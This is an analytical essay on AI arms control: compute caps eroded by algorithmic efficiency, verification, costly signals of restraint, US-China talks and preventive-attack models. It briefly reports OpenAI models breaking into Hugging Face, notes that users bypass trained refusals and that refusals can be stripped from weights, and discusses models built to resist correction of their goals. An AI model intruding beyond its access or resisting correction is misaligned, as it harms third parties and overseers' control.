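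The limit on unmonitored clusters helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need about two years at full speed to reach 10^24 operations. A government or company that wanted to cheat would have to hide a much larger cluster or link many small ones.

Unlike Daley's agreement, this one would create a stopping point, but developers have already passed it. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 by mid-2025. The agreement would prevent states from training more powerful models, but they could keep running existing ones and would retain whatever military power those provide, including the cyber skills that tests found in 2026.

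The draft would also let states keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could make breakout time too short, meaning here the time between deciding to defy the agreement and having a prohibited model. Critics of virtual nuclear arsenals raised much the same problem. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild.

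### How a fixed threshold weakens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a run of C operations after t years achieves what C × g^t operations achieved at the start. Suppose an agreement caps training at 10^26 operations. If efficiency triples each year, a run at the cap two years later achieves what 9 × 10^26 operations achieved at signing. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the same run achieves what 36 × 10^26 operations achieved at signing.

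| Yearly improvement | What a run of 10^26 is worth after two years, in operations at signing | Cap needed after two years to hold ability at the original level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | 10^28 | 10^24 |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^29 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Nobody knows the true rate, but several estimates are close to threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a factor of about 2.7 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers a factor of about 3 from the falling cost of running openly available models. Eli's forum post *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives a best guess of about 6.3.

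Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but called the method quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also estimates about 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast developers reduce the computation needed to match an ability that some model already has. This is the kind of progress that matters for a cap, but MIRI's figure depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability.

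A cap on training computation might also slow improvements in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to a few changes that save more computation as training runs get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. If so, part of the apparently steady progress came from developers building larger models, and a cap would stop that part. But the evidence comes from experiments with fewer than about 10^18 operations, far below any cap under discussion. Epoch AI thinks that much of the progress also came from better data, which developers could keep improving under a cap.

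Estimates of training efficiency also leave out some gains. Epoch AI warns that none of the estimates it reviewed fully counts improvements in post-training, the further training that teaches a model to reason or complete tasks. A model can also do better without new training if it uses more computation on each problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut the cost of running a model tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more computation in training.

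Where that trade also works in reverse, a developer under a cap could make up for at least a tenfold shortfall in training computation by using ten times as much computation on each answer. Combined with two years of threefold annual progress, a training run at the cap might match a run of 9 × 10^27 operations at the time of signing. This is a rough illustration, since the two gains may overlap and extra computation per answer helps much more with some tasks than others.

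### Lowering the threshold, counting chips and giving warning

Governments can respond by lowering the threshold. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes letting an international agency do this to compensate for better algorithms. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change the threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agreement's executive council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto that approval.

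States would need to estimate how far to lower the threshold. If training becomes 2 to 50 times more efficient each year, the range Epoch AI gives, a cap of 10^26 operations would have to fall to between 2.5 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^22 after two years. Progress also makes dangerous training possible on smaller clusters. After two years of threefold annual progress, 16 chips that once needed two years to match a run of 10^24 operations could do it in about 81 days. Barnett thinks that if progress continued long enough, a single consumer chip might be enough and limits on computation would no longer work.

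This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also warns that progress would continue through data and algorithms if governments controlled only computation. But research is much harder to inspect than a data center. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, and on the hope that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centers would probably keep them out of its secret research programs too.

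Supporters of compute thresholds can also point out that chips, unlike algorithms, are physical objects that inspectors can count. A small number of factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers. Barnett considers new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold. Smugglers have moved some of the sold chips, and governments may want to keep others at military sites. Even if hidden chips were a small share of the total, they might be enough to train a prohibited model.

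Counting chips also does not show what they are being used for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which the treaty banned. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable measurement that would reveal a dangerous AI system before it does harm.

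Daley's agreement is less vulnerable to these objections because it requires less of states. Neither side has to give up its own development, and a government that learns of a large training run before it starts can strengthen its defenses, prepare a response or ask for talks. An outdated threshold would miss smaller runs that had become dangerous, but governments would still get notice of the largest ones.

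### The shared interest that inspectors cannot supply

All of these proposals assume that the main AI powers want some restraint, or at least some warning, more than they want secrecy. Daley states this assumption but does not claim that it holds. He thinks it most plausible when both sides expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to last. If one government believes it is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, it has little reason to declare the training run that would provide it. The prospect of that advantage would lead it to reject an agreement that the trailing government would welcome.

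Scher and colleagues think fear could create the shared interest. If leaders believed superintelligence carried even a 10 percent chance of human extinction, winning the race would look much less attractive. They concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt development. A two-country agreement would also need to bring in or restrain everyone else, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years.

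Distrust alone does not rule out an agreement. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's nuclear forces despite deep mutual suspicion. Both governments had concluded that they would be safer with limits. But the talks on anti-satellite weapons failed even though both sides saw the danger of an arms race in space. An AI agreement would therefore need both a shared interest in restraint and inspections that the two governments could accept.

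## Whether a state with frontier AI can reassure its rivals

A nuclear threshold state can tell its rivals that it has not built a bomb, and inspectors can confirm part of what it says. A state that already has a frontier model, and has accepted no verified limit on training, has no comparable restraint to cite. It can promise not to use AI to dominate its rivals and try to give them reasons to believe the promise.

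Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if it acquired AI that made this easy. They call such a threat "trampling" and a policy of forgoing it "restraint". They think it far from clear that AI will ever give one country a decisive strategic advantage. But a rival that expects the United States to gain one might launch a preventive attack, and Patell and Guest propose restraint as protection against such an attack.

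A state's promise not to use a decisive strategic advantage is harder to believe than a threshold state's promise not to build a bomb, because the state already has the power in question. If Japan decided to build a bomb, its neighbors would probably have months to notice and respond, while the rivals of a state with a decisive strategic advantage might have no time at all if it changed its mind.

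### Why present behavior is weak evidence

Patell and Guest name two obstacles, one of which they call the power shift problem. The United States behaves as it does today partly because other countries can hurt it, so they can infer little from its conduct about how it would act if they lost that ability. Penalties can also lose their force. If AI made the American economy grow enormously, a fine that looks ruinous now might be trivial by the time it fell due.

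The other obstacle is the type shift problem. In theories of signaling, a state's "type" is the preferences that outsiders cannot observe, in this case how much it would want to dominate its rivals. Most of these theories assume that the type stays the same, but elections and appointments change who makes the decisions, and people's aims can change once they have more power. A Chinese official might believe the current American president and still worry about the next one.

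Threshold states have the same difficulty, since a new government can decide to build a bomb that the previous one did not want. But it would still have to build the bomb, and its rivals might detect the work.

### What different signals cost

A costly signal is an action that makes a statement more believable because the action is expensive. A government that mobilizes troops in a crisis, for example, shows that it is willing to make sacrifices to get its way. To signal restraint, a state would ideally take a step that an aggressive state would refuse to take.

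Suppose a rival will attack unless the state reassures it, and the state would lose 30 in the attack. A restrained state has no wish to dominate anyone, so avoiding the attack is worth 30 to it. An aggressive state expects to gain 100 by dominating the rival later and would lose that too if attacked, so avoiding the attack is worth 130 to it. The numbers are invented, but the structure follows Patell and Guest's formal model. The table shows how each state fares if the rival holds off whenever it receives the signal.

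| Signal | Result for a restrained state | Result for an aggressive state | What happens to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −30 | −30 | It attacks |
| Sunk cost of 25 | −25 | 75 | Both states pay, and the aggressive one later dominates it |
| Sunk cost of 50 | −30, because it refuses to pay | 50 | Only the aggressive state pays |
| Penalty of 90, due only on domination | 0 | 10 | The aggressive state dominates it anyway |
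| Penalty of 110, due only on domination | 0 | 0 | Neither state dominates it |

A sunk cost is one that the state bears immediately, whatever it does later. If the cost is 25, both states would accept it, so the rival learns nothing from the gesture. If the cost is between 30 and 130, only the aggressive state would accept it, because it gains more from avoiding an attack. A costly gesture of goodwill could therefore give the rival reason for suspicion.

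Installment costs come later, but the state must also pay them whatever it does. The usual example is the expense of maintaining a military base in an allied country. Rivals would learn no more about a state's intentions from five yearly payments of 5 than from a single payment of 25, since an aggressive state would make all five while it waited for its advantage.

A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a penalty only if it breaks its promise. In the example, the penalty has to exceed 100, because an aggressive state would accept a smaller one in order to dominate. Above 100, both kinds of state make the promise and keep it, so the rival can rely on the promise even though it still cannot tell which kind it faces.

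A penalty that large is hard to find. The usual penalty for breaking a public promise is damage to the government's reputation. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments normally respond to a broken promise by cooperating less with the state that broke it, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because the United States might rather be prosperous and admired than tyrannical, but they doubt that this would be enough.

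Reducible costs work more like a deposit, which the state pays at the start and recovers if it keeps its promise. A deposit of 110 would restrain the aggressive state in the example just as a penalty of 110 would, without relying on voters or foreign governments to impose the punishment. In Patell and Guest's model, however, the state also loses the deposit if the rival attacks anyway, so the state would want some assurance in return.

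Patell and Guest suggest computer chips as one possible deposit. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely for training and inference. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Because the chips would have no fixed return date, an aggressive state could not simply wait to get them back before breaking its promise. But the United States might use its new military power to retake the chips. To stop the host from destroying them first, it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

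In one situation, a large enough penalty could also reveal which state is aggressive. Suppose the aggressive state fears that its rival will catch up, and would lose more than 30 by not using its advantage. If the penalty for domination were above 130, this state would do better to fight immediately than to make the promise and either keep or break it. It would therefore refuse to promise, which would reveal to its rival that it is aggressive but would also lead to war.

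### Guarantees that remove the option

The United States could also try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. If rivals were sure it had worked, they would not need to know American intentions.

One kind of guarantee is that American models lack the skills to design new superweapons, carry out devastating cyberattacks or run exceptionally effective influence operations. Since such skills can arise as by-products of general ability, developers would have to remove or suppress them deliberately. The other kind is that the models have these skills but would refuse to use them to trample on other countries, even if the government running them gave the order. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that describes how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it.

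Developers do not yet know how to steer a model's behavior this reliably. Users regularly find ways to make models do what developers trained them to refuse. The American government might also oppose a guarantee that blocked military functions by design, because fear of such blocking was part of its case against Anthropic.

Rivals would also find it hard to verify a state's assurances. They would need to know that the models they knew about could not or would not help with trampling, and that no other highly capable models existed. To check the known models, they might have to learn details that would help them build better models of their own. They would also need to be sure that nobody had retrained a model after the inspection, since anyone with the weights can remove trained refusals cheaply. To rule out secret models, they might have to track much of the computing power in the United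 States.

A model could also contribute to trampling indirectly. If it helped engineers develop a new material or a better sensor, the armed forces could use the result to build a weapon without the model's further help. A guarantee that prevented this would have to cover much of ordinary science, and the country would then lose many of the civilian benefits it wanted AI for.

Developers already use models to help build the next generation, so a model that refused to trample might still help build a successor that did not refuse. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each model assists only with successors that carry the same guarantee. This would be very hard to achieve, and it could be dangerous because developers need to be able to correct mistakes in a model's goals, which the guarantee would deliberately make harder. Someone could also use the same technique to lock in much worse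 principles than respect for sovereignty.

The guarantee might be easier to apply to weapons than to models. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that work only in defense, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s. Such a weapon might fire only after an enemy attack, or disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. The location limit is simpler because the weapon only has to detect where it is. A weapon that fires only in response to aggression has to detect whether a war has begun, and both its owner and the enemy could gain by deceiving it. With either limit, a rival would also have to know that such weapons made up most of the arsenal and that the state was not building unrestricted ones elsewhere.

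### When partial reassurance might be enough

Patell and Guest concede that these measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. But they think real governments will be much less certain. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it to dominate others.

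Suppose a rival would lose 30 units by attacking and 300 by being dominated. Their model implies that attacking is the better choice only if the chance of domination is above 30/300, or 10 percent.

Suppose a rival will attack if it sees more than a 10 percent chance that the United States will use AI to dominate it. It sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 60 percent chance that an American government with such an advantage would use it. The overall chance of domination is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 15 percent, so the rival attacks. If signals of restraint reduce the chance of use from 60 to 35 percent, the overall chance falls below 9 percent and the rival holds off, although it still distrusts the United States a good deal. A rival that was certain the advantage was possible and that the United States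 would get it would hold off only if it put the chance of use at 10 percent or less.

The rival may also expect the advantage to be temporary. In that case, the promise only has to last until the rival catches up or finds another way to protect itself.

By the same arithmetic, reassurance could fail even if American intentions did not change. If a new model convinced the rival that the United States had a 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, instead of 25 percent, the overall chance of domination would rise from under 9 percent to 17.5 percent. Measures that had been sufficient could become insufficient within a month. The measures themselves might even raise the rival's estimate. Patell and Guest suggest tighter oversight of the Defense Department's most secret weapons programs, but they acknowledge that new rules for weapons derived from AI could be read as a sign that such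 weapons were close. They expect the benefits to outweigh this risk.

Rivals must also consider that a state's leadership may change. In their formal model, a rival attacks if a restrained government is likely enough to be replaced by an aggressive one, which would then dominate the rival. This seems too pessimistic where a binding penalty is in place. A penalty of 110 would also restrain new leaders who valued domination at 100. The danger remains if new leaders value it at more than 110 or if the penalty has lost its force.

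Laws could help reassure rivals because they are public and a new president cannot repeal them alone. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another state. The wording would matter, since a bill introduced in 2014 applied only to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might meet neither condition. Congress could also tighten the law on covert action, which sometimes allows the president to inform the congressional intelligence committees only afterward, "in a timely fashion".

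Current practice weakens this kind of signal. The Trump administration said it did not need Congress's approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, though some members disagreed. Even if Congress passed a new law on war powers, a rival would therefore want to know whether a president would obey it.

### The Rideout strategy and a pledge not to attack

A state can also try to reduce the danger by making itself harder to hurt. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, 2026), Frelinger and Mueller recommend this to the United States for the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled military capabilities as these change. The strategy is meant to help the country avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, rather than to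 win the race to AGI or slow it down. It draws on developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

Rideout requires less trust than restraint because a country that can survive an attack on its data centers and counter its rivals' new weapons has less need to believe their promises. This should appeal to people who, like Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, think states cannot trust rivals with superintelligence at all.

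But the strategy protects the United States, while Patell and Guest are concerned with the fears of China and other adversaries. Better American defenses would not show a Chinese official that the United States would not trample China. The official might worry more, because defenses that blunt a Chinese attack would also blunt Chinese retaliation. If China became equally resilient, each side would have less reason to fear the other's advantage, but the United States would then be relying on China to make itself harder to coerce.

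Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND proposal, combines the two approaches. Under his plan, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others, while keeping up with its rivals in AI, improving its intelligence on their programs and making society more resilient. Mazarr admits that promises alone would achieve little because the two countries distrust each other, but he sees them as a baseline for further measures.

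His plan depends on superintelligence arriving through many small, uneven steps, so that neither side ever faces a single moment when it must act or be dominated. In that case, modest promises could be enough, because neither side would gain much by breaking them at any particular time. If progress were sudden, the gain from domination could far exceed any penalty for breaking a promise.

### How company restraint looks to a rival

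American AI companies held back several times in 2026. OpenAI paused new training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to a consortium of companies. The companies lost time and sales by doing this, but the American government lost little. Their restraint therefore gives a rival little evidence of the government's intentions, which the rival most needs to know.

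OpenAI's pause was a sunk cost, because the company lost two weeks regardless of what anyone later did with its models. It could also resume training when it chose. A foreign government would also have struggled to confirm the pause from outside, since a data center can stay busy running models after it stops training.

A developer that withholds a model from the public still has the weights and can release the model to more customers at any time. A Chinese official could reasonably see Anthropic's consortium as caution about misuse, but could also see that it gave American companies a powerful model that Chinese companies could not use. Developers withheld models to prevent accidents and crime, and their decisions are fairly good evidence that they took those dangers seriously, but poor evidence of what the American armed forces would do with the same models.

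In September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors at the companies (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company can abandon it without breaking the law. The companies would pay for the controls, and the government gives up no military use of AI. Outside auditors could in principle make a company's claims easier to believe, but a rival state would have to see their findings and trust them. Even then it would learn how the company managed its models but nothing about the government's plans.

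### The dialogue between the United States and China

Talks between the US and Chinese governments are more relevant, because they involve the people whose intentions are in doubt. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference between them is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit itself had ended without a formal AI agreement.

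On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments were still developing the incident channel two days later.

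Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account said that the technology should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to the summary in a Czech news report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

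Neither government has given up a weapon or a model under the agreement, and breaking an unwritten understanding would do limited damage to either one's reputation. A rival could hardly check compliance, because the same weapon can work with or without a person approving its decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. Either side could also reverse the policy with a secret order.

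Even perfect compliance would not reduce the main fear. The agreement concerns who makes a military decision, and trampling is a decision a human could make. For example, a president could order an AI-enabled attack on a rival's nuclear command network.

The understanding may still be useful for other purposes. It addresses the danger that a machine will start or escalate a war by mistake, and an incident channel could help a government explain that an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face was an accident. Patell and Guest also see some value in sustained diplomacy. Private assurances are easy to make, but repeating them gives rivals some evidence that a government's aims have not changed. Officials who meet regularly can also learn whether the other side believes the assurances.

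American policy on chips is less reassuring. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centers. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. The United States can promise restraint while trying to stay ahead, as Patell and Guest's proposal assumes it might. But the further ahead it expects to be, the more tempted it will be to break that promise.

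The assurances also depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes Trump telling Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump has about two years left in office. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

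## Whether a missing stopping point increases the pressure to attack first

A government that does not believe its rival's promises might attack before the rival gets stronger. In the nuclear case, it has a reason to wait, because turning reactor fuel into a bomb takes months and it may still be able to act if the rival starts building one. If a frontier model becomes military power as soon as its developer finishes training it, that reason disappears. But the government also loses the clearest sign that it is time to attack, which is the rival starting to build a weapon, so the overall effect on the risk of war is hard to predict.

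### Why a rising state cannot buy peace in advance

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some bargain that would leave both better off than fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that states sometimes fight anyway, even when they know each other's strength and aims, because they cannot commit to keeping the bargain. A rising state could promise its rival generous terms for years to come, and the rival might prefer those terms to a war. But the rising state will later be able to demand better terms for itself, and nobody can hold it to the promise. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states know this in advance, so the declining state may attack while its chances are still good.

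A missing stopping point increases the pressure to attack first only if the balance of power shifts far and fast. In Powell's basic model, two states divide a prize that is worth 1 every year. Suppose, to use invented figures, that they value each year's share at 0.9 of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. Suppose also that a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it, leaving 8, and that the declining state currently has an even chance of winning what remains. By attacking now, that state can expect 4.

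If the declining state waits, it can get at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. From next year it has to leave its stronger rival at least as much as the rival could win by fighting. If the declining state's chance of winning has fallen to one in six by then, the rival could expect five-sixths of 0.8, or about 0.67 a year, from fighting. That leaves the declining state 0.33 a year, worth 3 today. Waiting is then worth 4 in total, the same as attacking. The state therefore attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall from 50 percent to below about 17 percent.

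This calculation lets the declining state keep everything that the two sides save by avoiding a later war. A stronger rival might instead make the demands itself and leave the declining state no more than it would get by fighting. A simplified version of another of Powell's models covers this case. Let p be the state's chance of winning now, p′ its chance next year, c its cost of war per year, and d the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. It attacks if

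p − d × p′ > (1 − d)(1 + c)

The left side reflects what the state gives up by letting its chances fall. The right side reflects the most it can gain by waiting, which is a year with the whole prize and without the costs of war. With p = 0.5, c = 0.2 and d = 0.9, the right side is 0.12, and the state attacks if p′ is below about 0.42, a fairly small decline from 0.5.

The two versions also differ greatly in how sure the state must be before it attacks. Suppose it thinks its chance of winning will either fall to 10 percent or stay the same. If it expects to keep the savings from peace, it attacks only if it considers the fall more than about 83 percent likely. If it expects its rival to take them, a likelihood of about 20 percent is enough, and a government could reach that estimate on little more than suspicion.

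Both versions assume that an attack ends the rivalry permanently, because wars in Powell's model eliminate one side. An air raid on data centers would leave the rival's government and engineers in place, and probably copies of its models. Suppose the declining state gets half of the prize each year before the shift and a tenth afterward. Preventing the shift forever would be worth 3.6 times the annual prize today, but delaying it by two years would be worth only about 0.7 times. A state should therefore accept much less loss and risk for a strike that only delays the shift.

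Powell finds a similar problem in preemptive attacks, in which a state strikes first because it expects the other side to strike soon. If two equally strong states each have a 65 percent chance of winning when they strike first, and a war destroys a fifth of the prize, each can expect 0.52 of the prize from a surprise attack. No division gives both that much. If the chance of winning is 60 percent, each can expect only 0.48, so a bargain is possible. An AI system that could disable an opponent's networks without warning might create such an advantage for the side that strikes first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hidden cyberattacks had already compromised its systems.

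### What warning time is worth

A rival can wait if it would detect the final step toward a weapon and could respond before the weapon was ready. Suppose again that a rival would lose 30 by attacking and 300 if the other state came to dominate it, and that it sees a 30 percent chance that the other state will eventually try. If the rival could not detect the attempt in time, it would expect to lose 90 by waiting, so it would attack.

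Now suppose the other state would first have to take a distinct final step, and the rival has a 90 percent chance of noticing and stopping it. The rival's expected loss from waiting is then 0.3 × (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 300), or about 17, so it holds off. It would hold off as long as its chance of stopping the final step was above about 74 percent. Waiting for the warning also avoids a war that would have been unnecessary in seven cases out of ten.

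The calculation assumes that a later attack would be no harder than an immediate one. If the other state is moving its equipment underground or spreading it over more sites, the rival has less reason to wait, no matter how good its intelligence is.

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro add that a threat of attack can influence whether a state chooses to arm. If rivals could see every step toward a new weapon, a credible threat would often deter a state from trying to build one, so no attack would be needed. Hidden arming is more dangerous because a state may start a program in the hope that nobody notices, and a rival may attack a state that has no program. One of their examples is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons program.

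Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe study a government that has imperfect intelligence about a rival's progress. An early attack may be wasted, since many weapons programs stall on their own. The government therefore does better to wait until it believes the rival's program is close to success.

Frontier AI weakens these reasons for restraint. Since companies build data centers to serve customers, a threat of attack would have to discourage a profitable industry as well as a weapons program. A long training run gives a rival some warning, but doesn't show what the model will be used for. A rival that waits for proof of military use may get that proof only when the model is already being used against it.

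Without a stopping point short of a weapon, a government would therefore have to decide whether to attack earlier, when the evidence is weaker. A government that would have waited for a neighbor to start casting uranium metal would, with AI, have to act on the size of a data center or risk learning of the danger too late. The pressure to act early is greatest for uses such as cyberattacks, which require little new hardware that a rival could see.

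### When states attacked nuclear programs

Nuclear history shows how governments behaved when they had such a gap. The eighteen cases Fuhrmann and Kreps collected include attacks that governments carried out and others they only considered. Governments were more likely to attack a country, or consider attacking it, when they had already fought it, when its regime was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policies diverged. This fits the contrast between Argentina and Belgium, whose similar technical means caused very different levels of concern.

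In two of the best-known attacks on nuclear programs, Israel struck a reactor before it began operating. It bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and in September 2007 it destroyed one that Syria had built in secret. Bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material, so Israel had a fairly clear deadline each time. A training run has no comparable deadline, because the developer can pause it, copy the unfinished weights and continue elsewhere.

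The Iraqi case also shows why a successful raid may not end a country's pursuit of a weapon. The attack removed one route to a bomb, but Iraq went on to pursue another, uranium enrichment, which the attack encouraged Saddam Hussein to hide. A strike on AI data centers could likewise push a government to move its training to hidden or underground sites.

Governments have also decided against attacking much larger rivals. American officials considered strikes on China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Eisenhower thought Americans might have to consider starting a war at the best available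 moment. Powell treats this as a separate motive for war. A state may fight because maintaining its defenses forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, although the Soviet arsenal was still small.

These cases are only a rough guide to AI. The countries whose reactors Israel bombed were weaker than Israel and had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both have large arsenals. The American decisions of the 1950s and 1960s are closer in that respect. They suggest that leaders who fear a large shift in power can discuss a preventive war without starting one.

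### How likely writers think an attack over AI is

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They think great powers would fear for their survival if a rival were about to develop superintelligence alone. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they predict cyberattacks on data centers, or even physical strikes on chips and power supplies.

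Researchers at RAND are more doubtful. In a May 2025 working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out a framework for judging when AGI might tempt states to go to war. The later RAND report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyzed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

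*Import AI 430* (Clark 2025), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, lists the report's four main variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger of an attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be rapid and the first mover's lead will last. If armed forces and economies absorb AI slowly, a trailing state has more time to catch up and less reason to attack. The time it takes to turn a model into military power can therefore reduce the danger even if rivals cannot use it to judge a state's intentions.

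The RAND report also considers a state more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This fits Powell's theory, since the first state to get AGI will lose ground once others catch up, but it reverses the usual picture, in which the trailing state strikes out of fear. The leader may also have new weapons or cyber tools that make an attack easier, while the trailing state would have to provoke a stronger opponent. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, likewise suggests that the first country with AGI might attack before its rivals had it. The leader can do this before its lead shrinks if a finished model can be put to military use at once, but rivals may catch up first if integrating the model takes years.

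Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), breaks the question into three premises and gives his own estimates. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the potential attacker.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
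| If both hold, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives his overall estimate of about a 25 percent chance that this kind of deterrence slows AI development. The first two premises matter more for the danger of an attack. They imply a 42 percent chance that China acts and causes a delay. His estimates also imply about a 17 percent chance that China does so and the United States refuses to back down.

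These figures look far higher than RAND's "low" probability of war, but they cover more than war. Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as missile strikes, and he considers the milder actions much more likely, so a person could accept his 42 percent and still think war improbable. His estimates are also personal judgments, and he notes that the premises affect one another. For example, China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to retaliate instead of giving way.

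### A race that the fear of disaster does not slow

Some theorists worry more about a race to deploy AI before it is safe than about attacks on rivals. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who can each deploy AGI first. The first mover takes most of the prize if the system turns out to be safe, but a disaster harms both players equally. The expected loss from disaster is therefore the same whether or not a player goes first, so the severity of the disaster does not affect the decision.

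The table applies Tan's formulas to an invented case in which deployment costs 10, the system has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for each player. What he calls the "suicide region" lies between the two values in each row. In that region, each player would rather deploy than let the other do so, even though deploying brings an expected loss.

| Second mover's share of the prize | A player deploys if the prize is worth more than | Deploying brings an expected gain only above |
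|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 120 |
| 25% | 40 | 160 |
| 40% | 100 | 200 |
| About 45% | 220 | 220 |

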